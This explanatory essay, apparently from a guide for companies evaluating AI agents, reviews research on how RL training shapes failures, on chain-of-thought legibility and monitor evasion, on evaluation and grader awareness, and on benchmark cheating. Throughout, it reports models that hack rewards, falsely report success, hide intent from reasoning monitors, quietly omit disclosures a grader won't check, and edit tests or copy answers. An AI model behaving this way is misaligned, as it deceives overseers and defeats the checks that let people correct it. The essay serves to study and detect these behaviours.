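How much these methods can change a model's failures depends partly on whether they teach the model anything new. Many developers think post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has, which is called elicitation. For example, a pre-trained model has seen both good and bad code and can write either, so RL may only need to make good code more likely. If that is generally true, RL should mostly produce failures the pre-trained model was already capable of.

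The two studies that Marks and colleagues cite on this question reached different conclusions. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data, which supports the view that training draws out abilities a model already has. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models seemed to gain new abilities. The studies used different tasks, so both could be right. RL has produced great skill at Go from nothing, but that result doesn't show how often RL creates new abilities in a model that already knows a lot.

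In *Absolute Zero*, the same kind of self-play raised the average score of the Llama model by about 3 points, a Qwen coding model of similar size by 10, and a larger Qwen model by 13. This pattern is a further hint of elicitation, which would help better models more because they have more existing ability to draw out. But better models may also learn new things faster.

All of this evidence is about abilities. Elicitation is less reassuring about conduct, because a pre-trained model can already imitate both a scrupulous reporter and a programmer who cheats on checks. Without teaching the model anything new, RL could therefore produce the combination imagined earlier for the company's new agent, which was accurate reports about dishonest work.

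An evaluator with access to the pre-trained model could run the same tasks on it many times. If the pre-trained model occasionally cheats on checks in the same way as the RL-trained agent, RL has probably made an existing behavior more common. If it never does so in thousands of attempts, RL is more likely to have created the behavior, and human characters are then less useful for predicting what else the agent will do. Marks and colleagues think this second case is most plausible for models trained in settings that people have no experience of, such as interpreting genomic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once.

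### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent trained to pursue a reward might be expected to fail in a purposeful way. *The Hot Mess of AI* tests this by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. When errors are squared, the two parts add up to the total:

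average squared error = bias² + variance

The paper defines incoherence as the share of the total that comes from variance. Suppose that 10 checks failed and an agent has to report the number:

| The agent reports | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 every time | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 half the time and 13 half the time | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 7 half the time and 10 half the time | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

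The agent in the top row could be hiding failures. The agent in the middle row makes equally large mistakes in both directions and gains nothing overall. The frontier models in the study became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

This is some evidence against expecting a single hidden goal behind most errors. It also means the company learns less from a single run of a long task than from a single run of a short one. But the measure can't identify a motive. An agent that misreads its logs in the same way every time has zero incoherence without intending anything. The agent in the bottom row might be hiding failures on purpose whenever it thinks nobody will check, and half of its error would still count as incoherence.

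The result also doesn't show that RL makes errors inconsistent, since long tasks are harder to keep track of however a model was trained. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, RL without a filter instead produced a model that was almost perfectly consistent and almost always wrong. Evaluators should therefore look for both consistent and inconsistent errors.

### Traits that pass through model-written data

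Model-written data can pass on habits that nobody would notice by reading it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), cited in ICLR Blogposts, call this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The lists contained nothing about owls, and the researchers filtered out anything that didn't fit the required format. Another model trained on these lists became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. Misaligned behavior could spread in the same way.

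People do not acquire traits this way; a student who copied out a teacher's lists of numbers would not come to share the teacher's taste in animals. However, the effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so it seems to depend on how a particular network stores information, not on any meaning hidden in the numbers.

The company should therefore ask whether the model that wrote its agent's training data came from the same pre-trained model as the agent. If so, reading the data isn't enough to rule out an inherited fault, and it makes sense to test the agent for faults already known in the model that wrote the data. The inherited fault may be ordinary, such as flattery, which a normal evaluation would catch.

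When models supply the grades, their mistakes matter too. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Without instructions on what to look for, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, where guessing would give about 50%. A written list of criteria raised the range to between 64% and 84%. People also fall for long and confident answers, so an agent trained by such a judge might fail in familiar ways, but more often. Using the same model to evaluate the agent would be a mistake, because it would probably miss the faults it had rewarded.

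Other model-written text may make assistants more predictable. The internet now contains a great deal of writing by and about AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues suggest that each new generation of models can draw on it to learn what an assistant is like, instead of relying on human characters alone.

Several results show that text about AI can influence how a model trained on it behaves. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to pre-training data made the final assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behavior made it behave better.

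The influence can be very direct. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that anything in the model's post-training rewarded it.

A familiar AI character would help evaluators, who could learn what to look for from earlier assistants. But that character may not combine traits the way a person does, and it could also pick up earlier models' failures from what people write about them. In a study cited by ICLR Blogposts, training a model on documents about reward hacking led it to hack rewards. Evaluators should therefore test for well-publicized failures of earlier models, even those with no human equivalent.

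### What developers disclose

To predict failures from training, an evaluator needs to know how developers trained the model. Research projects such as *Absolute Zero* publish their rewards and training steps, but their models are much smaller than commercial ones. Leading developers usually name their general methods without saying how much of the training each one accounted for. Even Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say only that post-training grew substantially during 2025.

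A customer is unlikely to get the full recipe, but the answers to a few narrower questions would help the company decide what to test:

| Question for the developer | If the answer is yes, test for |
|---|---|
| Did a grader compare the agent's reports with its logs? | Actions that the log leaves out |
| Did a grader only count passed checks? | Code that recognizes the checks |
| Did the agent write its own practice tasks? | Kinds of work that those tasks left out |
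| Did a related model write the training data? | Known faults of that model |
| Did a model grade the agent's work? | Faults that the same judge tends to miss |

Even complete answers wouldn't allow a precise forecast. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, who knew exactly how they had trained each model, fine-tuning and RL aimed at the same traits had only moderately similar side effects. The company can use the answers to decide which failures to add to its list, but not to determine how likely each one is. If the developer doesn't answer, the company should run all five tests.

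An agent's behavior can also change after training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarize lessons from its earlier tasks, then gave it those summaries while it worked. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its parameters hadn't changed. If the company's agent keeps notes from one job to the next, the company needs to test it with those notes in place.

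## Checking whether the model's written reasoning can still be read

Knowing how the developer trained an agent helps the company decide what to test for, but does not show whether a particular failure was deliberate. To judge intent, many auditors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. If the company's agent falsely reports a success, the auditor might suspect a lie if the agent wrote that nobody would check, or an honest mistake if it misquoted a line of the log. Both conclusions assume that the auditor can understand the reasoning and that the reasoning is related to what the agent did.

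### Why the text can drift

When a model learns by imitating human examples, training pushes every word of its reasoning towards what a person wrote, but RL on final answers doesn't. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with rewards for correct answers and the right output format, whatever the reasoning contained. If "12 plus 4 makes 16" and "twelve pebble four pebble 16" lead to the right answer equally often, these rewards favor neither. The persona selection model makes no confident prediction about reasoning text, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning will stay readable.

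In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that language drift has no upper limit under RL on final answers. They define drift as how badly a model predicts the reasoning and answers that people would write. Training by imitation does limit drift, because the examples stay a fixed distance from human language. The proof shows only that drift can happen. Other research suggests that RL tends to find solutions close to the original model, so Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a model has to discover new ways of solving a task.

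To test this, they trained versions of three small models on school mathematics problems, some by RL and some by imitation. They then cut each piece of reasoning short at ten points and had other models guess the final answer from what remained, without seeing the question. The RL versions' reasoning was harder to follow for Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems before training. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which already got about 61% right. Llama and Gemma models also had trouble following the reasoning of copies trained with the same RL but a different random seed, so even a closely related model may not be able to read the reasoning well. But these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of their text became as strange as the worst examples from large commercial models.

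Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance at the frontier. I think the proof supports a much weaker conclusion. A model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on the likeliest answer, and their measure counts this growing certainty as drift even if the reasoning stays exactly the same. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on problems people get wrong, and then gave the right answer, its words must have changed their meaning. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, which would be unusual for people on those problems but still readable.

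Evidence is mixed on whether making reasoning readable reduces performance. DeepSeek found that penalizing mixed languages made reasoning more readable but hurt performance. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy was preserved when training added rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and leads another model to the same answer. Training on a few good human-readable examples before RL also helped. The company can therefore also ask the developer whether anything in training rewarded or demonstrated readable reasoning.

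### Three explanations for strange text

When reasoning does look strange, there are at least three possible causes, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | How the text arises | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient code | The model finds a shorter or more useful way to write its working | Accuracy falls without the strange text |
| Useless habit | RL strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including words that did nothing | Accuracy stays the same without it |
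| Faulty hosting | Whoever runs the model has set it up wrongly | Another host gets readable text and equally good or better answers |

Training can reinforce a useless word by luck. If two attempts out of ten succeed and both happen to contain an odd word, training makes that word more common. An evaluator could learn something about how training changed the model if either of the first two explanations were right, but not if the cause were faulty hosting, even though the transcripts might look just as strange.

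### What happened with DeepSeek R1

Jose (2025) examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and reported that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and, among similarly trained models, in larger ones. Cutting the reasoning off once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the models were using text that people couldn't read.

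The R1 result came from three attempts at each of 100 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, and the average was 4.30. Anyone can download R1, so many companies run it for customers. Jose used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, and in this experiment it sent them to Targon.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist doubted the result. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning was long but fluent, and gibberish of this kind usually came from a badly configured server. Jose replied that the providers with legible output seemed to be the ones serving a degraded version of R1, quantized to save memory by storing its parameters less precisely.

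Nostalgebraist then reran the experiment with Jose's code and settings. Targon no longer offered R1, which left two providers, Azure and Novita. Azure's answers were often blank, apparently because the model had run out of room while still reasoning, so the final comparison used Novita:

| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
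| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three answers received a 5, the highest score in the rerun. GPT-4o's criticisms of those answers included repetition and difficult chemical notation. The paper gave a figure higher than 20.3% for the most illegible answers, which nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce from the shared data, but both figures are far above zero.

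Readability alone couldn't show which provider had the faulty setup. The answers are better evidence, because a damaged model is unlikely to do better at science. Novita's gain in correct answers over Targon is small enough to be chance, but the drop in incorrect ones is harder to dismiss. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. That gap may be exaggerated, since these were the questions where Targon's runs had gone worst. Quantization probably doesn't explain the difference, as both providers seem to have used the same kind. There was no comparison with DeepSeek's own service, which had stopped offering R1.

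Jose found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose also said the right precaution would have been to test each provider's accuracy instead of trusting its label.

Some of the paper's findings may still hold. Jose is still interested in the evidence that models make some use of illegible reasoning, and tentatively thinks the results for QwQ depend less on the provider. Illegible text could help a model somewhat even if readable text would help it more. But the 53% drop is hard to interpret, because cutting reasoning short removes ordinary work along with the gibberish. A fair comparison would also cut readable reasoning at the same point. In a separate analysis of 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall relationship between legibility and accuracy. In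 a later experiment by someone else, QwQ did better when it started from less legible reasoning, but the advantage disappeared after accounting for length.

The trends with size and difficulty need to be tested again on providers known to work properly. The claim about R1-Zero has independent support, since DeepSeek reported that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a model to detect it. Jose had heard a similar criticism, that the judge sometimes gave high illegibility scores to text that was merely hard to follow.

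### The odd vocabulary of o3

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 includes strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A badly configured outside host can't explain this, because OpenAI never released the model for others to download. Nostalgebraist, who doubts the R1 result, agrees that o3's reasoning on the same science questions typically starts out odd but readable and soon becomes much stranger. Researchers who studied scheming in o3 found that it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text. Such words were more common on science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they can't simply be a reaction to those tests.

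Repeating a word several times is a poor way to save space, so the repetition looks more like a habit than an efficient code. One of the researchers says it came almost entirely from safety training that OpenAI applied after the main RL. Before that safety training, the model had already begun to use familiar words in new senses. This may be worse for an auditor than the repetition, which anyone can see is strange. A sentence that looks normal but means something else will probably get past both a human reader and a judge model.

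Later OpenAI models haven't clearly stopped doing this. Sullivan and Koller quote GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which "Ear illusions" appears among remarks about finishing some code. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Without a random sample of transcripts, outsiders can't tell how much of any model's reasoning is hard to read.

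### Denser text in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, provides more systematic evidence from an automated review of several hundred thousand of the model's training transcripts. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few RL environments. The model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, and usually returned to a normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

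The worst case was a card puzzle, where most long attempts near the end of training began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. The published excerpt strings words together with hyphens and arrows, and includes rows of skulls, a German swear word and a long scream in capital letters. Parts look like a player's shorthand. For example, "K♣→t2" apparently means moving the king of clubs to the second column. This shorthand fits the idea of an efficient code better than R1's random words did, but the skulls probably didn't help solve the puzzle, so both explanations may be partly right. The reviewers saw little sign of deception and no clear evidence of unexpected goals.

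The change was milder in the finished model. Anthropic describes the reasoning as somewhat denser than before, with more jargon and clipped phrasing, and on rare occasions almost completely illegible. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5 also scored clearly higher than all three earlier models in the comparison on "illegible thinking", defined as reasoning that is unlike a human's and difficult to follow.

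The later cards don't show a steady rise in illegibility. Three weeks afterwards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported somewhat more illegibility than in earlier models, but described the text as mostly dense or repetitive, with an occasional word in the wrong language (quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated that model slightly less legible than Claude Opus 5 but more legible than both Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

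Comparing models within one card is safer than comparing them across cards, because both the scenarios and the judge changed. The judge was Mythos Preview in June and Mythos 5 in September, and Mythos 5 may find dense text easier to follow because it writes that way itself. According to the September card, the audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks, where the training review had found the worst text. The text from an agent that works for hours could therefore be much harder to read than its audit score suggests.

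### Readable text that doesn't help

Even perfectly readable reasoning can mislead a judge. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when training rewards something other than what the prompt asks for. They set up three tasks:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only for exceeding it.
- The prompt asked the model to score two answers that people liked equally, but the reward favored whichever came from Google's Gemini.
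- The prompt asked for working code, but the reward went to code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models with the wrong rewards did the unwanted thing at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and 59–67% of the time on the third. The control models, whose rewards matched the prompts, averaged 5% across all three.

GPT-5.6 Luna was used as a monitor to detect, from the prompt and the reasoning, whether the model was pursuing a different aim. It caught only 18% of cases. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the answer could be three times too long. A person who plans to write something short usually notices when it turns out long, but these models had learned to write about the task in the prompt and then produce whatever earned the reward.

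The monitor didn't see the answers, and anyone who did could have counted the words. The rewards were also much cruder than a developer's likely mistakes. But something similar could happen with the company's agent if it reasoned sensibly about the customer's problem while writing code that detected the checks. As a partial remedy, Yan and Hewitt had another model infer from the training attempts what the reward seemed to favor, then added that description to the training prompts. The models began to mention the real aim in their reasoning, and two measures of the monitor's performance rose by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points.

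Readers can also misjudge which parts of the reasoning matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by having the model continue many times with and without that step and comparing how often it reached the right answer. Training helped a model identify the important steps from the text alone, but it remained far from perfect when the final answer was correct. So an auditor may point to an incriminating sentence that made no difference to what the model did.

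A weak judge may have particular trouble with a strong model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether weaker models could finish a task when given incomplete reasoning from 12 stronger ones. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped least. How much the reasoning helped also predicted how well weak monitors could check dense mathematical or logical reasoning, though it was less predictive for reasoning based on facts. This difficulty may be ordinary, since beginners also struggle with an expert's notes. But a company that keeps its 2024 judge to save money may find that the judge can no longer follow a 2026 agent's reasoning.

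### A check the company can run

The company can find out in a few days whether its judges can still use the agent's reasoning:

1. **Sample by length and task.** Take ten transcripts for each combination of five kinds of work and four lengths, including the longest the agent will produce in real use. A random sample would contain mostly short, routine tasks, where the text is likely to be clearest.
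2. **Have people and models rate them.** Two programmers and the judge model rate each transcript separately. They should also predict the agent's next action, once with the reasoning and once without it. If the reasoning doesn't improve their predictions, a high readability rating means little.
3. **Compare providers.** If more than one company hosts the model, run the same tasks on at least two of them and check accuracy as well as readability. If one provider's text is stranger and its answers are worse, suspect the hosting first. For a model that only its developer hosts, the company can at least repeat the tasks on another day.
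4. **Judge again without the reasoning.** Give the judge the same transcripts with the reasoning removed, and count how many verdicts change.

The last step shows how much depends on the reasoning. The company's count of false reports doesn't, so it would be no less useful if the reasoning were unreadable. Conclusions about intent are more vulnerable to unreadable reasoning. Suppose the agent's report contradicts the log in 60 audit transcripts, and the judge calls 50 of these honest mistakes when it can see the reasoning but only 20 when it can't. At least 30 verdicts then depend on the reasoning, and a person should read those transcripts. They should look for text they can't follow and for actions that don't fit the reasoning, and remember that a model can suspect it is being tested without writing so.

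When nobody can follow an agent's reasoning, the company should record the agent's intent as unknown. If it counted those cases as honest mistakes, an agent would look more innocent as its reasoning became harder to read.

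## Checking whether the model behaves differently when it expects to be graded

An agent can suspect that it is being tested without writing that down, so even an auditor who understands all of its written reasoning may not notice. If the company's new agent recognized the 40 impossible tasks as a test of honesty, the fact that it made only one false report is weak evidence of how honestly it will report to a manager who has stopped reading the logs.

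Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Grader awareness is its attention to how its output will be scored. A model can have either without the other. An agent might treat a customer's request as genuine but still write its report in the style that graders rewarded during training, or it might recognize a test without identifying what the test measures.

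Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 includes an example that combines the two. In a simulated hospital, the model found an order for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A machine was due to dispense it, and no pharmacist was on duty. In its reasoning, the model described this as "a classic agentic safety test", worked out what the test probably measured, and decided to raise the alarm but not change the order.

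### People who guess the purpose of a study

Psychologists have long had this problem with people. They use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants guess a study's purpose and adjust their behavior to match. A student who thinks an experiment is about generosity may give away more money than usual, which makes the amount a poor measure of the student's generosity. Experimenters try to prevent this by disguising the study's purpose, and they often ask participants afterwards what they thought it was.

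Models have read a great deal about how companies test AI, so it is not surprising that they make guesses about the tests they are given, as students in psychology experiments do. Asking a model about its guesses afterwards is less reliable than asking a student, because the model may show internal signs of suspicion that it never mentions. RL can also shape these guesses. It puts a model through a huge number of graded attempts, compared with a student's single session, and the model can come to associate grading with details of the training tasks, such as prompt wording or the available tools, that would mean nothing to a human reader.

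Anthropic describes a case of unspoken grader awareness in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The model was auditing expenses and noticed that one receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. A readout of its internal activity at the same point included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. Anyone who read only the reasoning and the report would probably have thought the model forgot to include it.

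### Four instruments

The expense case came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces a short text description of a model's internal activity at one token (a word or part of a word). Testers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. However, the descriptions sometimes include invented details, and they may reflect the topic of the conversation instead of anything the model has concluded.

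A probe is used to test a model's internal activity for one chosen concept. To build a probe for grader awareness, Anthropic recorded the model's activity at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of similar sentences that also mentioned training and grading. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction. If each recording had two numbers instead of thousands, the plain sentence might produce (2, 1) and the grading sentence (2, 4), so the direction would be (0, 3). The tester then scores how closely other activity points in that direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Activity of (1, 3) scores 0.95, and (3, 1) scores 0.32. A probe can mislead if the sentences also differ in some other way, such as formality.

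The simplest method is to ask the model, after a conversation ends, how likely it is from 0 to 1 that the conversation was an artificial test. Anthropic asks three times and averages the answers. Unlike the other methods, this doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the company could do it too. But the question itself may raise a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

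These three methods can detect awareness but can't show whether it affects behavior. To test that, researchers use steering, in this case weakening a direction such as (0, 3), and see what changes. They also weaken unrelated directions for comparison, because any interference might alter a model's behavior. One of the unrelated directions Anthropic used represented the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

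The fifth method, sparse autoencoders, is a standard tool for splitting a model's activity into features, but Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with it. Anthropic suggests that the autoencoders may not contain the relevant features, or that its procedure for interpreting each feature may not be good enough. In either case, it suspects that the concept is difficult because it combines several simpler ones. An auditor who had used only this tool might have concluded that the model had no grader awareness, even though NLAs and probes both found it.

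### Grader awareness during training

Anthropic studied a version of Mythos 5 on coding tasks from the model's training. This version differed in important ways from the released model. Anthropic divided the training environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders, some of which are models. It then sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, had an NLA describe them, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed unspoken awareness of a grader.

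Awareness of a grader was common in the environments with a high risk of exploitation and much rarer in the others. Usually the model seemed only to register that a grader existed. Sometimes it seemed to be working out how to satisfy the grader, but almost exclusively in the high-risk environments. Probes also gave higher scores to the high-risk environments and, within them, to the transcripts that the NLA method had flagged.

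In the high-risk environments, grader awareness rose during training. Noticing a grader increased more than trying to exploit one. A monitor that searched the written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions also showed an increase, but it flagged far fewer transcripts than the NLAs did, so relying on the reasoning alone would have missed most of the cases.

Steering against grader awareness mainly changed how the model presented its work. Three habits became less common:

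- describing minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions

The model's reward for behavior also fell, which suggests that graders had been encouraging these habits. Its solutions to the coding problems stayed much the same.

These habits could still distort the company's results. A sentence like "I followed your instructions exactly and want to be open about one judgment call" makes a report sound honest, and a judge model might score the report higher for that reason. The company can check this by removing such sentences from a sample of reports and having the judge rescore the edited reports. If the scores fall, they depend partly on presentation.

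Anthropic found little grader awareness when its own staff used the model for real work, so some features of the training tasks must have prompted it. Researchers then rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests and added parts of the software that normally surrounds the model. The presentation habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on something else in the training prompts.

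Anthropic has no reason to think that grader awareness seriously harmed the model's alignment, but it acknowledges that it did not test this directly. It suggests testing this by strengthening grader awareness and seeing whether the model cheats more.

Mythos 5.1, a later model, showed a different trend. Anthropic counted transcripts in which the model openly discussed a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The model did so in more than half of its long agentic coding attempts at the start of RL, and the rate then changed little. That RL run therefore can't have created the habit, which may have come from human text or an earlier stage of training. In environments designed to teach good conduct, the rate was only about 5% at the end of training. This is still the more worrying figure, because a model that thinks about how these graders work may learn to satisfy them without learning good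 conduct.

### Suspicion during audits

To study evaluation awareness, Anthropic compared audits of Mythos 5 with real coding sessions inside the company. Some audits continued or reconstructed a real session, others placed an invented scenario in a working coding environment, and the rest simulated everything. The model was least suspicious in the audits built from real sessions. Probe results for these audits were similar to those for real work, but the NLAs and follow-up questions still showed clearly more suspicion than in real sessions.

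The instruments all separated audits from real use to some extent and gave higher scores to stranger scenarios, so they seem to measure something real. But their scores correlated only weakly across audit transcripts. There may be several kinds of evaluation awareness, or some of the instruments may be inaccurate. Until researchers know which, a low score on one instrument isn't enough to rule out evaluation awareness.

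With Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that probes couldn't tell audits built from real sessions apart from the real sessions, but follow-up ratings could. The reverse was true for audits that used invented scenarios in a working coding environment. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which kind of audit was more realistic, depending on the method used.

Better design may not remove all suspicion, because some scenarios would probably seem odd however they were written. Anthropic had another model rate how suspicious the Mythos 5 scenarios were, from 1 to 10. A question about money and happiness scored 1. Scenarios that scored 9 or 10 included a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, and a file in which an earlier copy of the model explained how to get around its security restrictions.

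This matters less if the same emergency would also make the model suspicious in real life, because the audit would then reproduce the conditions it is meant to predict. Otherwise, the audit may be misleading. Anthropic can't yet tell which is true because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

The company's problem is easier, because agents run into missing files and conflicting requirements all the time. It could build its tasks from real jobs that failed, but it should be careful with sessions recorded by its 2024 agent. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that a transcript written by one model is unlike what a newer model would normally produce, and that relying on a few real sessions can tie an audit too closely to one situation. It would be safer to give the new agent the original files and request and let it start from the beginning.

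### What silence shows

Anthropic's auditors found nontrivial, explicit suspicion of being tested in about 6% of Sonnet 5's transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. This was substantially more than in earlier models. Opus 5, released less than a month later, mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic says it doesn't know why. Mythos 5.1 mentioned testing about as often as previous models.

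A model may voice less suspicion that it is being tested without having become worse at recognizing tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, using new methods to make the scenarios realistic. When left to work without any sabotage already under way, the model raised the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of attempts. But when the institute asked it to tell real transcripts from artificial versions of them, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. The institute therefore said it couldn't be confident that good results on its evaluation represented behavior in real use. The model may not have recognized the tests while working, but because it could recognize them when asked, its failure to mention a test is only weak evidence that it hadn't noticed one.

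Measures of spoken suspicion can also disagree. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Anthropic found more spoken evaluation awareness in the model than in other recent models, while data from Petri suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic generally underestimates evaluation awareness. It also warns that most of the evaluators belong to the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the Mythos 5 study, in which Mythos 5 played the investigator and Claude models judged the NLA descriptions.

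Sometimes a model recognizes a test so obviously that the test loses its value. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. In all three scenarios, the model's output often described the situation as a test. The suite was many variations on the same three stories, so Anthropic assumed that the model also recognized the tests when its output didn't mention them.

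Recognizing a test doesn't always improve behavior. Monitoring flagged some transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 as concerning. In these transcripts, internal readouts suggested the model sometimes thought it was in a fake environment meant to test whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. People who believe nothing is at stake may also be careless. So the company can't assume that the agent's score on a test it recognized overstates how well it would behave in real use.

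### Do models seek reward or act from character?

Researchers disagree about what grader awareness reveals. Some think that heavy RL teaches models to pursue whatever they expect a grader to reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence for this by comparing an earlier and a later stage of an experimental version of o3. Evaluation came up in its reasoning in 2.0% of attempts at the earlier stage and 20.6% at the later one, although the training in between was meant only to improve its abilities. The reasoning included attempts to recall similar tests and guess what their designers wanted. In one scenario, the model searched for files with names like "grader".

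Others think that models act from a fairly stable character, like the one in the persona selection model, to which RL has added habits. They point out that models that cared only about grades would be much less useful in everyday work than current models. They also report that some annoying habits continue after a user objects. The model agrees that the habit is unwelcome and then repeats it, whereas a model trying to please its judge should stop. This evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the other side replies that models still cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding work.

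A third explanation doesn't require models to want reward. A model learns from human text how companies train and grade AI. If thinking about the grader sometimes leads to a better score, RL makes such thinking more common. This explanation predicts that models will think about the grader less when nothing in the situation resembles a test. Anthropic found low grader awareness in real use, which fits this prediction, although a model with learned habits might show the same pattern.

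The Mythos 5 experiments suggest that both expectations and habits play a part. Weakening the model's awareness of a grader reduced its presentation habits, so they depended partly on what it expected of a grader at the time. Realistic prompts also reduced these habits but left most of the awareness in place, as we would expect if prompts that looked like training tasks had triggered the habits directly.

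When Anthropic reviewed a sample of its tests on dangerous abilities, it also found 16 transcripts in which Opus 5 found a way to raise its score but chose not to use it, for example because it considered this a hack. A model aiming only for a high score would have used it, unless it expected a penalty for cheating.

The company can look for grade-seeking by running its 40 impossible tasks with two versions of the instructions. One says a reviewer will compare every report with the log, and the other says only the number of passed checks will count. If the agent writes one false report under the first version and nine under the second, its honesty depends heavily on what it thinks the grader values. Similar counts would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent might not believe the instructions or might recognize both versions as a test.

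### Cheating on tests of ability

A model that looks for ways to satisfy a grader can also get a misleadingly high score on a test of ability. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation as solving a task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, even if the model broke no explicit rule and had no reason to know better. When a model does this, its score may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does.

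Suppose two coding models can each fix 60 out of 100 bugs. One of them finds another 20 fixes in the project's later history and copies them, so it scores 80. The two would still do equally well on a new bug with no fix to copy. NIST points out that such loopholes make comparisons unfair by effectively penalizing models that follow the intent of the instructions.

NIST gives several examples of models cheating on evaluations. METR saw models change the tests or scoring code. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common tests that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

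The company's 40 tasks can serve the same purpose. If the agent passes all the checks on a task thought to be impossible, either it cheated or the task was possible. The company should record the check results on those tasks as well as the honesty of the reports.

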